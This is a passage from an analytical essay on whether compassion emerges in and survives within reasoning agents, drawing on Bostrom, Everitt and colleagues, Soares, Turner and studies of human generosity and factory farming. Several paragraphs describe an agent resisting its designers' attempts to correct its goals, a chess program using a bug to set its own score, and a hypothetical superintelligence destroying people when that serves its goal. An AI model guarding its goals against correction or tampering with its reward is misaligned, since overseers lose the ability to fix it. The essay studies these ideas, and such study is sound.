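The difference between what models say they prefer and how they act is harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues mainly asked models what they preferred, so the models never had to give anything up. The games do require a choice, but a model that gives away 50 points loses nothing it can use, whereas a person who gives away half their money has less to spend. This makes the model's generosity less impressive and its greed less worrying. A better test would make helping interfere with a task that the model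 had strong reasons to complete, and would not present the choice as a game.

### What an uncontaminated test would need

The simulated robots learned without human examples but could do very little, and the far more capable language models learned from people. To separate compassion from imitation, researchers would need agents that became general without human text, human feedback or a reward that already included others' welfare. These agents would have to develop in a world varied enough to require broad reasoning.

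Researchers could then raise many populations and change one condition at a time: whether young agents need care to survive or start fully capable, whether agents depend on partners, and how well they plan ahead. If concern appeared only where young needed care, that would support the parental-care view. If it appeared only in populations that planned poorly while they came to rely on partners, that would support the shortcut view. If every population of good reasoners developed it, even those whose members had never depended on one another, the case for general reason would be much stronger than it is now.

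The test of concern would have to rule out the same alternative explanations as the animal experiments, such as a fixed response or a wish to escape. The agent would also need to meet a stranger who could never return its help or tell anyone about it. The stranger's needs should differ from the agent's, so that an agent that merely projected its own needs would give the wrong help. The researchers would still have designed the world, so they would need to repeat the experiment in many different worlds, including some where cooperation never benefits the agent.

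## Whether compassion lasts as foresight and power grow

An experiment that showed where compassion comes from would not show whether it lasts. Animals can't rewrite their motives, and people can do so only slowly and in part. A general agent might work out why it cares about others, notice what it gives up by caring, and decide to stop. Soares thinks an AI could easily do this. The main counterargument is that an agent that cares about others now will consider them when it judges any plan to stop caring.

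### Why an agent might protect its care

Bostrom (2012) explains in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Suppose someone offers a doctor a pill that would make her perfectly content but indifferent to her patients. She wants them to recover and foresees that she would neglect them after taking the pill, so she refuses it.

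The doctor refuses because she predicts that the pill will change how she acts, and because she judges the result by what she wants today. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that both matter. They modelled agents that can rewrite their own goals at any moment, and compared three designs, called realistic, ignorant and hedonistic.

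To apply these designs to the doctor, suppose she cures 10 patients a month while she cares and would cure 2 a month after taking the pill. Her satisfaction, judged by the standards she holds at each point, would rise from 5 out of 10 to 10.

| Type of doctor | Score if she keeps caring | Score if she takes the pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: counts cures and foresees that she will change | 10 | 2 | Refuses |
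| Ignorant: counts cures but assumes she will act as before | 10 | 10 | Has no preference |
| Hedonistic: counts her future satisfaction | 5 | 10 | Takes it |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that finds a bug that lets it set its own score to the maximum, whatever happens in the game. A hedonistic program would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess. A realistic one would not use it, because doing so would make its future self stop trying to win. A realistic program may still change itself in harmless ways, such as by making its code run faster.

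Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original standards. Their proof also assumes that an agent knows exactly what each change would do to it, which real agents often don't. For example, a recruit who joins an army to protect people may not foresee how far a war will harden him. An agent with greater foresight would make fewer such mistakes, so on this argument foresight helps to preserve compassion.

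However, the same reasoning would preserve any other goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly chosen goal. It will also want to keep its goals from changing, even if the designers meant those goals to improve as it learned. An agent that cared only about its own family could refuse to start caring about strangers, because its family would then get less. Compassion could therefore last, but it may also stay limited to those the agent already cares about.

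### When the argument fails

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, since any sensible agent will drop a subgoal that has stopped being useful. He imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might treat people well for as long as this helped it calculate more digits, then destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more.

Compassion may not last even if it is a final goal. Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals. First, if others can read its motives, it may want motives they will trust. This could lead it to adopt compassion, or to give compassion up if it wants its enemies to believe its threats. Second, it may want to satisfy or frustrate others' wishes about what it should value. Third, it may have goals about its own goals, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to become one motivated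 by compassion. Fourth, maintaining a goal takes memory and processing, so an agent that expected almost never to meet a suffering stranger might delete its concern for strangers to save space.

People often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Parents-to-be evidently don't protect their present goals as strictly as the realistic chess program does. Some people also want to change their goals to reduce conflicts between them.

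So the argument works best for an agent whose concern for others is final, settled and consistent with its other goals. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* examines the wider theory that includes this argument. It finds the criticisms of that theory far from conclusive, but still recommends caution about the theory's predictions.

### What reflection does to half-formed kindness

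Soares thinks an AI's kindness would probably not be settled or consistent when the AI began to examine itself. Training might have made it kind only in some circumstances. For example, it might be kind when it thought about particular people but recommend ruthless strategies when it thought about game theory in the abstract. On noticing the conflict, it could decide that the game theory was right and replace its kindness with something that did the same job without making it care about anyone.

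In another of his examples, an AI is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. Similarly, many people would save a child drowning nearby but do little for children dying far away. Someone who notices this inconsistency may decide to care about distant children too. The AI might instead decide that its concern for the person in front of it was a mistake.

A weaker motive can win out over a stronger one. Soares describes a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the unease may lead them to give up the mockery, even though the pleasure was much stronger. A small difference in how a mind settles conflicts between its motives could therefore greatly change its behaviour. Soares admits that each of his AI examples is implausible on its own and offers them only to illustrate this general point.

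The researcher who had reviewed the shard theory essays replied that if an agent already valued altruism for its own sake and approved of valuing it, it would try to avoid settling its remaining conflicts in ways it expected to corrupt its altruism. The reviewer agreed with Soares that getting a value through the earlier stage, when the agent has some altruism but has not yet endorsed it, is probably difficult.

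Turner made a similar reply in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares's critique of Turner's plan for training an AI to make diamonds. He argued that an AI that mainly wants diamonds will reject a plan it expects to make it want something else, because the plan leads to fewer diamonds. Turner explains the reformed mocker in the same way. The person did not endorse the mockery, and their kinder values opposed it, so those values could remove it. This differs from saying that reflection can remove any value for reasons nobody understands.

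Turner also expects an agent to compromise between values that compete only for resources. An AI that wanted both diamonds and staples could use some materials for each without abandoning either goal. Compassion might survive this way even if it weren't the agent's strongest motive. But a compromise would be harder if another of the agent's goals directly required others to suffer.

Another participant in the discussion thought that reflection would favour the values most involved in planning, such as a desire for knowledge or power. This person had an urge to eat ice cream whenever they saw it, but they planned around the urge rather than treating it as morally important. If an agent's compassion were only a wince at the sight of injury, the agent might plan around that too. A parent who arranges their week around a sick child has a concern that already directs their planning, so it would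 be much harder to dismiss as a quirk.

Soares is therefore most convincing about agents that begin to rewrite themselves while their kindness is still a collection of reflexes. His argument is weaker for an agent that already makes plans for others' sake, because the part of its mind that decides which motives to keep already cares about others. But such an agent could still make a mistake when editing its motives, and it might not be able to undo it.

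### People who can ignore selection

Humans are the only known general reasoners who began with compassion. A contributor to LessWrong argued that they have turned out well. People can now have sex without having children, yet many choose to have them, some through expensive fertility treatment. They also adopt children, protect tigers and buy malaria nets for people they will never meet. Kindness may have evolved because it helped people's ancestors reproduce, but people stayed kind after they became able to ignore that function.

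Critics replied that this looks like failure when measured by reproductive success. A sperm donor can father hundreds of children with little effort, but very few men try. Having 200 children instead of two would be a hundredfold increase, while the gene that lets adults digest milk spread quickly through some populations with a reproductive advantage of only about 5 per cent. In many rich countries, people now have too few children to replace themselves.

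The critics are right that people don't pursue what selection rewarded, but this isn't evidence against compassion lasting. The contributor had combined the claim that people kept pursuing what selection rewarded with the claim that they kept the values they already had. Sperm donation is strong evidence against only the first claim.

Compassion can also last but lead to unexpected conclusions. A commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* observed that a few people dislike suffering so much that they favour the sterilisation or death of all living things. These people still care about others, but most people with similar feelings reach a very different conclusion. This is a real example of the sensitivity to reflection that Soares describes.

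Humans provide only limited evidence about whether compassion would survive in an agent that can modify itself. People cannot yet edit sympathy out of their own brains, and each generation is born with much the same social drives as the last. Human kindness may have lasted partly because people had no way to remove it.

### Does thinking make people less generous?

If compassion is a shortcut that reasoning replaces, people might give less when they have time to think. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published ten studies that seemed to support this. In one laboratory study, groups of four strangers played a public goods game once, so nobody could expect to gain from a reputation for generosity. The researchers told some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among the people who followed these instructions, those who hurried gave about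 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan they had published in advance. Among all participants, those told to hurry gave 0.4 percentage points less than those told to wait. Among only those who obeyed, the hurried group gave about 10 points more, much as in the original study. But the second comparison excluded 66 per cent of the people told to hurry, because they missed the deadline, and only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait, because they answered too soon. If slower people tend to give less, excluding them makes the hurried group look more generous than it was.

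The replication therefore gives no evidence that time pressure makes people kinder. It also doesn't show that reasoning is harmless to generosity, since waiting 10 seconds before deciding about a few dollars is very different from examining one's values. Some language models gave less after reasoning, but that finding doesn't support the original claim about people.

Intelligence can increase cooperation. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested participants' abstract reasoning, then had high scorers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other, and low scorers do the same. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a pairing lasted four rounds on average. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over the session cooperation rose in the high-scoring groups and fell in the others.

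The difference largely disappeared when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent. The high scorers were apparently better at seeing when it was worth giving up an immediate gain to keep a partner. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and trust, had only a temporary effect on cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that foresight need not make people uncooperative, but it is weak evidence about their compassion, because a calculating player with no concern for anyone could have followed the same strategy.

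### Reason and the widening of concern

Vlerick (2020), in *Explaining human altruism*, argues that reasoning extends altruism beyond the purposes it evolved for, and he borrows Singer's image of an escalator to describe this. He thinks human social motives evolved for cooperation within groups with strong norms, so they can't fully explain why people donate anonymously to foreigners or worry about unborn generations.

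Some researchers explain help for strangers as a misfiring of instincts that evolved among people who knew one another. Vlerick replies that Westerners who give money to starving Africans know that the recipients are not members of their group. But an evolved motive can misfire even when people hold no mistaken belief. Like the taste for cheeseburgers, sympathy for a stranger may persist in people who know that the stranger will never repay them. Donors' knowledge that the recipients are outsiders therefore doesn't show whether they give because of reasoning or a misdirected feeling.

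Vlerick has a better argument from the origin of moral norms. Many people help others without much thought because their society expects it, but someone first had to question the older norm, and others had to accept the reasons for changing it. He also cites a study in which altruistic behaviour rose with education, and suggests that educated people may be better trained to reason about morality. The study's own explanation was that they might have absorbed their society's norms more thoroughly. Educated people also tend to have more money and security, so the correlation is weak evidence for either explanation.

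Vlerick does not think reason alone creates concern for others. In his view, reasoning has no content of its own, and people without empathy or a sense of fairness would probably use it to benefit themselves and their close relatives. He calls these evolved dispositions a moral compass that reason powers.

### Power and security

Power may weaken compassion even in someone who reasons well. In 2008, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues asked pairs of strangers to tell each other about events that had caused them great suffering. Listeners who felt more powerful in their everyday relationships reported less distress and less compassion. Differences in how accurately they read the speaker's emotions did not explain this. The researchers thought these listeners were probably less interested in forming a relationship with the speaker. However, they measured people's sense of power instead of changing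 it, so less compassionate people may have been more likely to feel powerful in the first place.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasise security instead. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that human morality can be exclusive or inclusive, depending on people's circumstances. Signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarce resources or violent outsiders, tend to produce hostility toward other groups. Concern for strangers develops more easily once people are safe and prosperous. Buchanan and Powell compare this to water fleas that grow protective armour only if they detect predators.

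They don't claim that security is enough. People also need institutions and arguments that encourage them to extend their concern to others. Even when a population is safe, a leader can turn it against a minority by describing that minority as a threat or a disease. The theory fits much of the history of moral reform, but rich and secure societies also differ from poor ones in education, trade and law, so it is hard to tell how much security contributes.

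Power and security often increase together, but they may affect compassion differently. A person whom nobody can harm can be generous safely. If nobody can help them either, they lose the reasons for concern that came from depending on partners. A very powerful agent would be in both positions, so its compassion would have to rest on something other than need.

Concern for others can also gain power. Another commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argued that selfish individuals often stay out of political struggles because one person's effort makes little difference. People who care about the outcome take part anyway, so their values can come to dominate a society. This advantage depends on many people having to act together, and a single agent with enough power would not need allies.

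### Factory farming

The treatment of farm animals is a test of compassion because the animals can neither repay help nor threaten revenge. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. That is about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. Many of the animals spend their lives in crowded sheds or cages. Technology has greatly increased people's power over them, but concern for their welfare has not grown as much.

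People still care about animals. Over the past two centuries, many countries have passed laws against cruelty, and in 2012 the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens. Many people who eat chicken would be upset to see someone hurt one. But industrial farming keeps the animals out of sight, so shoppers can buy the meat without seeing an animal suffer. Compassion that depends on seeing distress may last for centuries and still have little influence on a system like this.

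More reasoning does not necessarily close the gap between people's moral opinions and their behaviour. In a survey of American professors published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Studying the arguments may have changed many ethicists' opinions, or people with those opinions may have been drawn to ethics. In either case, the two groups differed much less in what they said they ate than in their opinions about it.

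A defender of reason could answer that concern takes time to widen, since campaigns against slavery took generations to succeed. The same may prove true of farming, but the number of farmed animals has grown enormously in the meantime. An agent whose power grows faster than its concern can do great harm before its concern catches up, even if its compassion never fades.

Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, making AI follow human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A machine that learned people's present preferences and then protected those preferences from change would preserve people's indifference to chickens along with their love for their children.
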